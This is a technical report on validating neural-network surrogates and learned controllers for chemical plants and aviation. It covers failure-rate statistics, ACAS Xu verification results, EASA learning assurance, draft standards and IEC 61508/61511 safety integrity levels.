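Model predictive control (MPC) and learned controllers both depend on an accurate model, but they fail differently. MPC predicts values that engineers can compare with the next measurement, and most MPC controllers use the difference to correct later predictions. Its typical failures come from gains with the wrong sign and from settings whose performance the surrogate overestimates. A learned controller usually outputs a move without a prediction, so engineers have to keep the simulator running beside it to get a comparable warning. If the simulator removed heat too easily during training, the controller has learned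 that error, and the error doesn't appear on the operator's screen. Training can also reward moves that work only because of a flaw in the simulator.

Limits are easier to change with MPC. If an operator lowers the maximum tank temperature, the next calculation uses the new limit. A learned controller may keep using the old limit until someone retrains it, unless its designers made the limit an input. However, its response time is short and predictable, whereas an MPC calculation may not finish in time.

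Refineries use neural optimizers that combine the two designs. Imubit, a Houston company, trains a network on a unit's operating records and then trains a controller on that network. The controller sends targets to the refinery's existing control system, and basic control and the safety systems stay in place beneath it. Because Imubit uses a learned model where Yokogawa used a simulator, the controller inherits any gaps in the records. The company's case studies report gains in yield and profit, but these are vendor claims, and even an accurate profit figure would not show how often the controller fails.

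### What failure-free hours show

Suppose that a controller fails at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $t$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda t}$. With 95% confidence, a failure-free record rules out every rate for which this chance is below 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda t} < 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda > \frac{\ln 20}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t} .$$

The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about $3/t$.

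| Time without a failure | 95% upper bound per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours (the 2022 trial) | 0.0036 | 12 days |
| 4 years | 0.000085 | 16 months |
| About 340 years | 0.000001 | 114 years |

The trial shows that the controller can work, but by itself it cannot rule out a failure every 12 days. The four-year record is much stronger evidence. If every failure placed a demand on the safety instrumented system, four years without a failure would limit demands to about 0.75 a year, within the usual limit of one a year for low-demand operation. With a trip that fails once in 100 demands, the controller would cause an accident at most about once in 130 years. The 840-hour trial alone would only limit demands to 31 a year and accidents to about one every three years. A modest record is therefore useful when the plant has an independent trip, but without one the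 controller would need centuries of failure-free operation to support the same limit on accidents.

This result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. If even one event in the four years had put a demand on the safety system, the bound would rise to about $4.7/t$, or 1.2 demands a year, which is over the limit. The phrase "without problems related to the model" is too vague to rule out such an event. Salako and Muhammad show that when a log records a safety monitor's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even a cautious attempt to use the data can lead to a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A plant's log should likewise separate needless production cuts from missed hazards, and should include every time an operator stopped the controller.

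The calculation also assumes that the controller and its conditions stay the same. The 35-day trial took place in winter, so it provided no evidence about summer. A supplier also cannot add up the hours from many plants, because each plant has its own model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment.

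They also answer a question that matters more to operators, which is how long the next failure-free period is likely to be. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance of running for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t} .$$

After 840 good hours, the chance of another 840 is only 50%.

### Why longer testing cannot close the gap

Reliability targets for the most critical software are far beyond what testing can show. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

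Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to project how reliability would improve as faults were found and fixed. For one program, the trend implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In their example, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times.

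Butler and Finelli accept that testing can demonstrate very high reliability if a system acts rarely and the test can run much faster than real time. A slow process can meet both conditions. Suppose a controller acts every 15 minutes, as the Yokkaichi operators did. One failure in a million hours is then one in four million moves, and about 12 million simulated moves without a failure would support a claim of that reliability. At a tenth of a second each, they would take two weeks. However, this calculation assumes that successive moves are independent, which they are not on a column, and that the simulator represents the plant accurately. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made huge simulated tests possible, but that the doubt was now whether the test equipment and its assessment of each result could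 be trusted.

They also denied setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can validate. The limit depends on the system and on the other evidence available. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar position in the international standard for safety-related software, which recommends statistical testing but notes that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate that way.

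### Adding evidence from before the trial

By the time a controller reaches the plant, engineers have evidence from its design, simulation and perhaps proofs. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the operating record, but normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one, and the choice of prior strongly affects the result when a test produces no failures.

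Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is at or below a design goal $\epsilon$. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. They applied it to miles driven by autonomous vehicles. With hours in place of miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a required limit $p$ after $t$ failure-free hours is at least

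$$c = \frac{\theta\,e^{-\epsilon t}}{\theta\,e^{-\epsilon t} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-p t}} ,$$

where $\theta$ is the prior confidence and $\epsilon$ is below $p$. In the least favourable case, a good controller has a failure rate of exactly $\epsilon$, while a bad one is only just worse than $p$ and so is the hardest to expose.

Suppose a plant needs at most one failure in 10,000 hours, and the designers aimed for one in 100,000. The table shows how long the controller must run failure-free to reach 95% confidence.

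| Prior confidence in the design goal | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 years |
| 80% | 2.0 years |
| 90% | 11 months |
| 95% | None |

The classical bound requires a 3.4-year trial, although its "95% confidence" refers to how often a bad controller would fail the test, not the probability that this controller is good. Strong prior evidence can therefore cut a trial from years to months. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make testing feasible for vehicles in which confidence is already high. But testing the most demanding claims would remain impractical, because a trial with limits 100 times stricter would take about 95 years even with 90% prior confidence.

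The method's weak point is that an assessor who starts out confident enough needs no trial at all, as the last row of the table shows. If the 95% comes from tests on a simulator that wrongly assumes a clean jacket, the formula's result contains the same error. The standard calculation also treats each hour as an independent trial, although consecutive hours on a column are very similar. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative approach to results that may depend on one another.

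Salako and Muhammad describe an approach by Bishop and colleagues that suits staged commissioning. The operator limits exposure at first, and each period of safe operation supports a cautious prediction about the next. A plant could fix the length of each stage in advance and widen the controller's limits only if the operating record supports doing so.

### When the plant changes

A record from last year is evidence about this year only if the plant and the model are still the same, and chemical plants change often. The right response to a change depends on its cause.

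| Change | Effect on the model | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst ageing | Predicted conversion becomes steadily too high | Estimate the catalyst's activity and use it as an input |
| Fouling | Predicted heat transfer becomes too high, until cleaning | Estimate heat transfer from live data, or clean sooner |
| New feedstock | The model may lack an input for the difference | Return to the advisory stage until tests on the new feed pass |
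| Sensor drift | The reading changes but the process does not | Recalibrate the sensor and don't retrain |

Retraining lowers the error figures in all four cases, but it can also hide faults and cause new errors. After sensor drift, the retrained network reproduces the false reading, which removes the disagreement that could have revealed the fault. After fouling, the retrained model becomes wrong again as soon as someone cleans the jacket. In the reactor with coolant at 298 K, a model trained on the fouled plant would then predict a temperature 4.5 K too high. Overestimating the temperature is safer than underestimating it, but an optimizer might respond by cooling the reactor too much and losing conversion.

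Successful control makes later retraining harder because it leaves few large deviations in the records. The Yokkaichi controller holds the column's level within 5% of its target, and the staff want to reach 2%. A network retrained only on recent data could lose accuracy in upsets that the old version handled well. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the older data and the simulated upsets in the training set.

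### When the model changes

A retrained network can have the same inputs, outputs and size as the old one and still behave differently in conditions where data are scarce. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long period of operation without failure. Zhao and colleagues treat a component that has been thoroughly retrained or moved to a new environment as having a new, unknown failure rate. The old operating record still counts, but only to the extent that an assessor can justify a belief about how the old and new rates are related. A controller that keeps learning while it runs never builds up a record for any single version.

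One reply is to base the safety claim on a part of the system that doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple, conventional safety subsystem catches most of a learned component's failures, the reliability of the whole may stay roughly constant through small updates. In a plant, that subsystem would be the independent trip. But they note that a new version can fail in new ways. For example, a high-temperature trip would not stop a retrained controller from overfilling the tank.

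Process safety law already covers such changes under a procedure called management of change. The US process safety management rule requires written procedures for changes to a process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures. Before making a change, the plant must consider the change's technical basis and effect on safety, authorise it, and inform and train the affected staff. Only replacements in kind are exempt, meaning those that satisfy the design specification, such as a new pump of the same type.

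The rule does not mention neural networks, but new weights are hard to defend as a replacement in kind. A pump's specification determines what the pump will do, but specifying a network's inputs, outputs and average error leaves most of its behaviour undetermined. The safest reading is that every retrained model is a change and needs revalidation before it acts on the plant. Small automatic corrections in the existing design, within limits the plant has approved, are part of the approved model and need not count as new changes.

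The plant can revalidate each new version of the surrogate with a fixed set of tests, including the error in each operating region, long runs and start-ups near the runaway threshold. Any mathematical proof has to be redone, because it applies only to the exact weights used in it. The out-of-domain detector needs a new threshold if its training data have changed. The new version can then run in shadow mode beside the old one, which quickly shows where they disagree, before it takes control within tight limits. A surrogate in a training simulator needs the same tests on data and a new run of every exercise, but not the trial on the plant.

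The plant also needs a fallback when it replaces a model. The Yokkaichi staff are building a new model and plan to return to the current one if the new one doesn't work. This is a good precaution as long as the old model still fits the plant. If a new catalyst or feedstock prompted the retraining, the old model is wrong too, and the fallback has to be conventional control.

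## How aviation has assessed neural surrogates for certification

Aviation regulators must approve a safety-related system before an aircraft may rely on it, so developers of airborne neural networks have had to find evidence that regulators would accept. Several of the best-documented cases involve surrogates. In one, small networks replaced a huge table of collision-avoidance advice, and in another, a network replaced a slow calculation of an aircraft's braking distance.

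### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

Developers of airborne software normally follow the DO-178C standard. They write down what the system must do, break this into detailed requirements, write code for each requirement and trace every piece of code to the requirement it serves. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement, because it might do something nobody intended. The amount of evidence they need depends on the software's design assurance level (DAL). The levels range from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through C, where it could have major effects, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

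A learned network breaks this chain. Engineers can require a surrogate to predict a temperature to within 1 K, but nobody can trace one of its 13,000 weights to a specific requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a standard for airborne machine learning, and their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), identify this missing link as one of the main gaps in current certification.

Test coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. Engineers use it in ordinary software to find code that no test has run, which suggests a missing test or an unneeded function. But every input to a network exercises nearly all the arithmetic, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

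DO-178C still applies to the program that runs the network. Following it can help show that the aircraft's computer multiplies and adds correctly, but not that the weights are right.

### Collision avoidance in 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers used a model of how encounters unfold to score every advisory in advance, and stored the scores in a table. The table's seven inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they reach the same altitude, and the previous advisory.

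The table takes up more than 2 GB, even after the developers thinned it out by a factor of about 180. A recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). The developers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time to equal altitude (nine values). Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, and all 45 together take up less than 3 MB.

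Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of an early prototype with Reluplex, one of the first verifiers able to handle networks of this size.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low scores are best) if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
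| The advisory is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | Proved |
| The advisory is as expected throughout a particular region (four properties) | 1 each | Proved |
| The network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer |
| After a weak left turn, with large vertical separation, the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

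The run times that Katz and colleagues list add up to about ten days. Checking the last property revealed an input for which the network's advisory was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had also shown this error, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

The 35 violations of the second property led to a different decision. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers report that this behavior was later judged acceptable, so the property had been stricter than necessary. Engineers who prove properties of a plant's surrogate will face similar decisions and should record why they accepted each violation, because it is tempting to relax a requirement after a model has failed it.

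### Collisions in the closed loop

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analyses the networks and the aircraft's motion together.

One analysis of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance worked backward from near collisions, defined as two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. It divided all such situations into about 1.27 million small sets. For each set, it calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and ran the networks to find which of those positions would have produced the turn needed to reach the set. It repeated this step until no earlier positions remained or it reached a starting point where the aircraft were more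 than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's range. Such a starting point meant that the system could lead the aircraft from safety into a near collision.

Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the networks, to keep the number of cases finite. When they found a path to a collision, they replayed it with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and tried again.

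Their assumptions favored the system, since the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed every advisory immediately. The search still usually took less than a minute to find a collision, and the original networks failed in the same encounters. In one, the system's own aircraft was slow and the intruder fast, so even turning as soon as the intruder came into range was too late. The cause may be the system's limited range, and the table would have the same limit. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder wrapped around from −180° to 180°. The direction had hardly changed, but the network's input had jumped from one extreme value to the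 other.

Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe for only part of the operating range, where the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered all 3.7 million cases in that part and took 32 minutes. However, the required range starts at 100 feet per second, and airliners cruise at less than 1,000 feet per second (about 1,100 km/h). At 964 feet per second, Bak and Tran found another collision. The proof also covers only the rounded system, so developers would have to install the rounding in the aircraft for the proof to apply.

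The system's developers had earlier simulated 1.5 million encounters, with realistic maneuvers and sensor noise, to estimate the risk of collision. Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size under their own assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, batches averaged 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain none. In 150 million simulations at equal altitude, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. Random simulation can therefore miss whole types of failure, even with far more runs than most process surrogates will get.

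*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compares neural networks with the lookup table and finds them consistently less accurate where the table calls for a turn than where it reports no conflict. Average accuracy hid this weakness because no-conflict cases outnumber turns. Most process surrogates have the same kind of imbalance in their data.

### Keeping part of the table

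In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that uses the network only where a verifier has shown that it agrees with the table. As Christensen and colleagues describe the design, engineers divide the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines. For each box, the verifier checks whether every advisory the network could give is consistent with the table. If it can't confirm this, the engineers store the table's entries for that box in a "safety net". In flight, the program uses the table's entry if the current input lies in a stored box, and otherwise runs the network.

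The study covered one slice of the problem, with the aircraft at equal altitude and both speeds fixed, which gave 304,000 boxes. The two best designs agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. Their networks needed 122 and 218 MB, much more than the original 3 MB but within the memory of a modern flight computer. The safety nets added only 162 and 39 kB, though these figures probably cover just the slice the researchers verified.

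The hybrid restores traceability between requirements and code. Engineers can treat the table as the complete specification, so a system that agrees with every entry meets every requirement, regardless of the network's individual weights. A weak network is acceptable because it only makes the safety net larger.

Christensen and colleagues built hybrids for two simplified, open-source versions of the system. They ran each network at every point of the table's grid, about 2 million points for horizontal advice and 36 million for vertical advice, and stored the points where it was wrong. The networks were right for at least 97% of the data. The hybrids were almost 1,000 times smaller than the tables for horizontal advice and more than 10 times smaller for vertical advice. The researchers trained and tested on the same data, which would normally invalidate a test, but here the grid contains every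 case in the specification. However, aircraft also fly between grid points, and checking only the grid points guarantees nothing about the space between them unless the program rounds its inputs to the grid. The 2021 design avoids this problem by using boxes.

Neither hybrid can be safer than its table. If the table's advice leads to a collision, a perfect copy's advice will too, so someone still has to analyse the closed loop.

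A table would be practical for the cooled reactor, because three inputs at 100 levels each give a million cases, and a laptop can solve the equations for all of them. The Italian refinery surrogate has ten inputs, so even a coarse table would take centuries of simulation. A plant can use the simulator as the fallback, but without a complete table it can't show in advance that the network agrees with the simulator everywhere else.

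### Shifting predictions to the safe side

For some quantities, an error is dangerous in only one direction. If a surrogate underestimates an aircraft's braking distance, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, whereas an overestimate may lead the crew to reject a runway that was long enough, wasting time and money. *A High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, 2020) uses this asymmetry by adding a margin to a network's braking-distance predictions and deriving bounds on the remaining chance of an underestimate.

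Let $d(x)$ be the reference model's distance in conditions $x$, $\hat d(x)$ the network's prediction and $s$ the margin. The claim to support is

$$P\big(d(x) > \hat d(x) + s\big) \le p .$$

A simple way to choose $s$ is to run both models on $n$ fresh random cases and use the network's largest underestimate. By the same arithmetic as for a test without failures, the chance of a larger underestimate in a new case is then below about $4.6/n$, with 99% confidence. Limiting that chance to one in 1,000 therefore requires 4,603 cases.

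The method makes the predictions less accurate. Suppose the network's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 m. The largest underestimate in 4,603 cases will typically be about 36 m, so the shifted prediction will be 36 m too long on average. A limit of one in ten million would raise the typical margin only to about 55 m, but would need 46 million runs of the slow reference model.

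Even rare large errors greatly increase the margin. The reactor surrogate in the earlier example is off by 0.2 K in almost every case but predicts 54 K too low in one case in 1,000. A sample of 4,603 cases will almost certainly include one of these, so the margin becomes 54 K. With that margin added, the surrogate would show the safe steady state of 324 K as 378 K, the temperature of a runaway. A margin that varies with the operating region would be more useful, but each region would need its own sample.

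Knowing how the reference model behaves can turn the probability into a certainty. The reactor's steady temperature never falls as the coolant gets warmer, so if engineers run the simulator at coolant temperatures half a kelvin apart, the result at the warmer end of each interval is an upper bound for the whole interval. If a verifier proves that the surrogate stays at or above these bounds, the surrogate can never underestimate the simulator's temperature. The resulting overestimate is small except in the interval that contains the jump, where the surrogate predicts the runaway up to half a kelvin of coolant temperature too early.

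For many process variables, neither overestimating nor underestimating is always safe. Overestimating the reactor's temperature protects against a runaway at first, but a controller that responds with too much cooling lets unreacted A build up in the tank, and a warm start from that state runs away. Shifted predictions are also unsuitable for a training simulator, because trainees would learn the wrong temperatures for the plant. The method works best for a single limit, such as the highest coolant temperature that a controller may set.

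### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wanted an approach that would also work for networks without a table or a safe direction. From June 2019 to February 2020, it worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company building camera-based systems for aircraft, to develop an approach they called learning assurance. Developers justify the data and the training process instead of individual weights, then show that the finished model performs well enough on new inputs. EASA turned the idea into detailed objectives in concept papers in 2021 and 2024.

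The process begins with the operational design domain, the conditions in which developers intend the model to work. For the simplified collision-avoidance systems, Christensen and colleagues define it by the range of each input, such as a distance of up to 56,000 feet. They also mention a definition that includes the weather and the pilot's reaction time. Learning assurance amounts to showing that the operational design domain lies within the validity domain, the region where evidence exists. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, adds that the operational design domain determines which data developers should collect.

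The data must cover this domain without critical gaps. Developers set requirements for completeness and accuracy, check the data against them, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and the final test. They also record how they produced each version of the model, so that an auditor can trace a fault to the data or the training run. Such a record might have exposed the simulator's assumption of a clean jacket, because it would show where the heat-transfer value came from and when someone last checked it.

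EASA's objectives also call for a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that applicants typically combine extensive tests with theory, such as measures of the model's complexity. The theory alone can be nearly useless. If a network's weights take up $B$ bits, the simplest complexity bound says, with 99% confidence, that its failure rate on new cases exceeds its failure rate on $n$ training cases by at most

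$$\sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2 + \ln 100}{2n}} .$$

One ACAS Xu network has about 13,300 weights of 32 bits each. With a million training cases, the bound on the gap between its failure rates in training and on new cases is 0.38, so a network that never failed in training could still fail in up to 38% of new cases. A separate test on 10,000 cases gives a bound of 0.015 for a network of any size. More refined theory can tighten the first bound, but a separate test is easier for a surrogate whose simulator can produce fresh cases. Both bounds assume that new cases come from the same distribution as those used for training or testing.

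After approval, developers have to monitor the model in service. They also have to show that moving it from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware has not changed its behavior. According to Werner, regulators have set the objectives but have not yet given guidance on which tools and methods meet them.

### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in all areas of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations would have to define each system's operational domain, show that their data represent it, set measurable performance indicators and detect deviations in service. A certified model could not keep learning in operation, so developers would retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a documented change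 process. The proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be.

EASA has yet to link the general specifications to the existing rules for each area of aviation, and plans to do so in a second proposal. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on September 10 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no person present.

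The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual projects. In one of the first, Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, used a compact neural network as a surrogate for a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It chose a function at level D, the lowest level with any effect on safety, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company described the network, its operational design domain, its data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could meet the existing rules. This is a useful precedent for a surrogate that advises operators, but it provides little support for one that acts on its own.

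### The draft standard

Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been preparing a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. The draft is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It treats a model and the data processing around it as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. Developers first apply learning assurance to this unit, then implement it under the existing software and hardware standards.

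The first issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and don't change in service. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue. Developers also can't use the first issue if the safety assessment assigns the function a level above C, the middle of the five. Most process surrogates would meet the limits on learning technique because they learn offline from simulator results, but the Yokkaichi column's controller would not, because it learned by reinforcement.

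The standard, ED-324, is late. SAE members submitted about 1,800 comments on a draft in the first ballot, which ended in April 2025, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

The FAA's more basic concern is that the draft focuses on how developers build a model and gives too little attention to the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and to show that the deployed system meets them. Reviews of the development process and tests of the finished model each catch errors that the other misses. A careful process can still produce a network with the wrong gain, which a sensitivity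 test would reveal. Testing the network against the clean-jacket simulator would not reveal the simulator's wrong heat-transfer value, but a review of the data's origin might.

### What a process plant can use

A plant could adopt most of learning assurance without waiting for a standard. It could declare an operational design domain for each surrogate, keep the final test data separate, record the origin of every version and prevent surrogates from learning while in service. It could also follow aviation's example by first using surrogates to advise operators and by keeping neural networks out of the most critical functions.

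In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also suggests that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently verifies all its output, but that if people rely on unchecked output for safety, the evidence should be proportionate to the risk. Under this rule, a surrogate that searches for good set points would need little evidence if engineers ran every result through a trusted simulator before using it, but much more if it sent set points directly to the controllers.

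The economics of a long assessment are less favorable for refineries than for aircraft. A manufacturer builds many aircraft to one approved design, so it can spread the cost over the whole fleet, and a fault found in one aircraft leads to a correction in all of them. Each refinery has its own equipment, feedstock and controls, so a surrogate approved for one is unproven at the next. A supplier could still reuse the training program, the out-of-domain detector's software and the test procedures, but each plant would need new data, a new validity domain and new test results.

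Aviation's strongest results also depend on a fixed and complete reference. The collision-avoidance table doesn't change, and its advice is by definition the correct output for the network. A process simulator only approximates the plant, and the plant drifts away from the simulator over time. Freezing a model and controlling its updates prevents unexpected software changes, but a frozen surrogate of a fouling reactor becomes less accurate as fouling builds up. The surrogate's operational design domain therefore has to include limits on the plant's condition, such as the lowest heat transfer at which the surrogate remains valid, and someone has to measure that condition regularly.

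An aircraft about to collide can't stop in mid-air, so its collision-avoidance system has to give the right advice. But most process units have a safe state, and an independent trip can take them there whatever the surrogate predicts. A plant surrogate can therefore be less thoroughly proven than an aircraft one, provided the trip acts early enough to stop a runaway.

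## The functional safety standards and laws that apply to process plants

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective equipment working when needed, such as a trip that shuts off a reactor's feed before a runaway reaction. The basic standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers programmable safety systems in every industry. IEC 61511 is the version for process plants, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) contains the full set. Manufacturers of safety equipment mostly follow IEC 61508, while plants that select, install and operate the equipment follow IEC 61511. A plant that programs a safety function in a general-purpose language, which a neural network would normally need, must also meet the software part of IEC 61508.

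### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Under IEC 61511, a team first lists what could go wrong, often with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which examines each part of the process for deviations such as "more temperature" or "less flow". The team then decides how much each hazard's risk must fall and which layers of protection will reduce it. Teams often do this with layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of the initial failure by each layer's probability of failing.

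Suppose the reactor's coolant pump fails once every ten years, and the control system sets the coolant too warm once every ten years. Either failure starts a runaway, so runaways start 0.2 times a year. Operators fail to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the relief device fails one time in ten. Without a trip, the vessel would burst 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 times a year. If the company tolerates one burst in 100,000 years, the trip must cut that rate by a factor of 200, so it may fail on at most 0.5% of demands. The standards divide such targets into four safety integrity levels.

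| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The reactor's trip therefore needs SIL 2. A surrogate can change this requirement even if it isn't part of the trip. If a learned controller sets the coolant too warm once a year instead of once in ten years, runaways start 1.1 times a year. The trip must then cut the risk by a factor of 1,100, which requires SIL 3. If operators have learned from a training surrogate that warm coolant is harmless, the alarm no longer protects the plant against this event, and the required factor rises from 200 to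 2,000.

Under IEC 61511, the team can't assume that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless the system meets the standard. Decades of experience support this kind of assumption for conventional controllers. A learned controller would have to run for about 30 years without failure to support a rate of one failure in ten years with 95% confidence.

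### Random and systematic failure

Safety equipment can fail at random, as when a relay's contacts weld together. If such failures stay hidden until the next test, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and $T$ is the time between tests. A trip with one hidden failure per million hours and a yearly test has an average of about 0.44%, just good enough for the reactor. With a test every two years, the figure doubles and the trip no longer meets its target.

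A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or maintenance, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. A network's wrong prediction is a systematic failure because the same weights give the same wrong answer to the same input. Two identical copies of the network would make the same mistake. IEC 61508 therefore requires techniques for software design, review and testing that become stricter at higher SILs, rather than assigning software a failure rate as it would a relay. It grades the result as a "systematic capability" from 1 to 4.

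A statistical test can still provide evidence. If simulated demands were independent and resembled real ones, 919 without a failure would be enough for 99% confidence that the reactor's target of 0.5% is met, but the techniques required for the SIL would still apply.

### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in April 2010 (IEC, 2010). Its software part, IEC 61508-3, includes a table of software architecture techniques that marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at SILs 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation about it at SIL 1. This entry covers only programs that use AI to correct faults, although engineers often read it as a ban on neural networks. A developer may also use a technique marked "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor.

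The other techniques in IEC 61508-3 are a bigger obstacle because the standard, like the aviation software standard, expects developers to derive code from detailed requirements. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on this problem, TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has identical text. An annex covers the techniques in IEC 61508-3 one by one. Most of them, including interface tests, stress tests and version records, also apply to the software that runs a neural network. Coding standards apply to the libraries but hardly to the weights, and tests that cover all the code may still cover the inputs poorly. According to the annex, formal proof is possible to some extent but "hardly possible for the whole AI system".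 That is now too pessimistic for the network in a small process surrogate, but formal proof is still hardly possible for the plant around it.

### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 is guidance, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its main contribution is an example scheme that classifies an AI component by its role and by how well engineers can assure it. The scheme has six usage levels.

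| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety system, where it can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Runs in the safety system but makes no automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps only to develop the safety system, and the resulting function can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system, and the function makes no automated decisions |
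| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly |
| D | Is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because engineers have segregated it and controlled its behavior |

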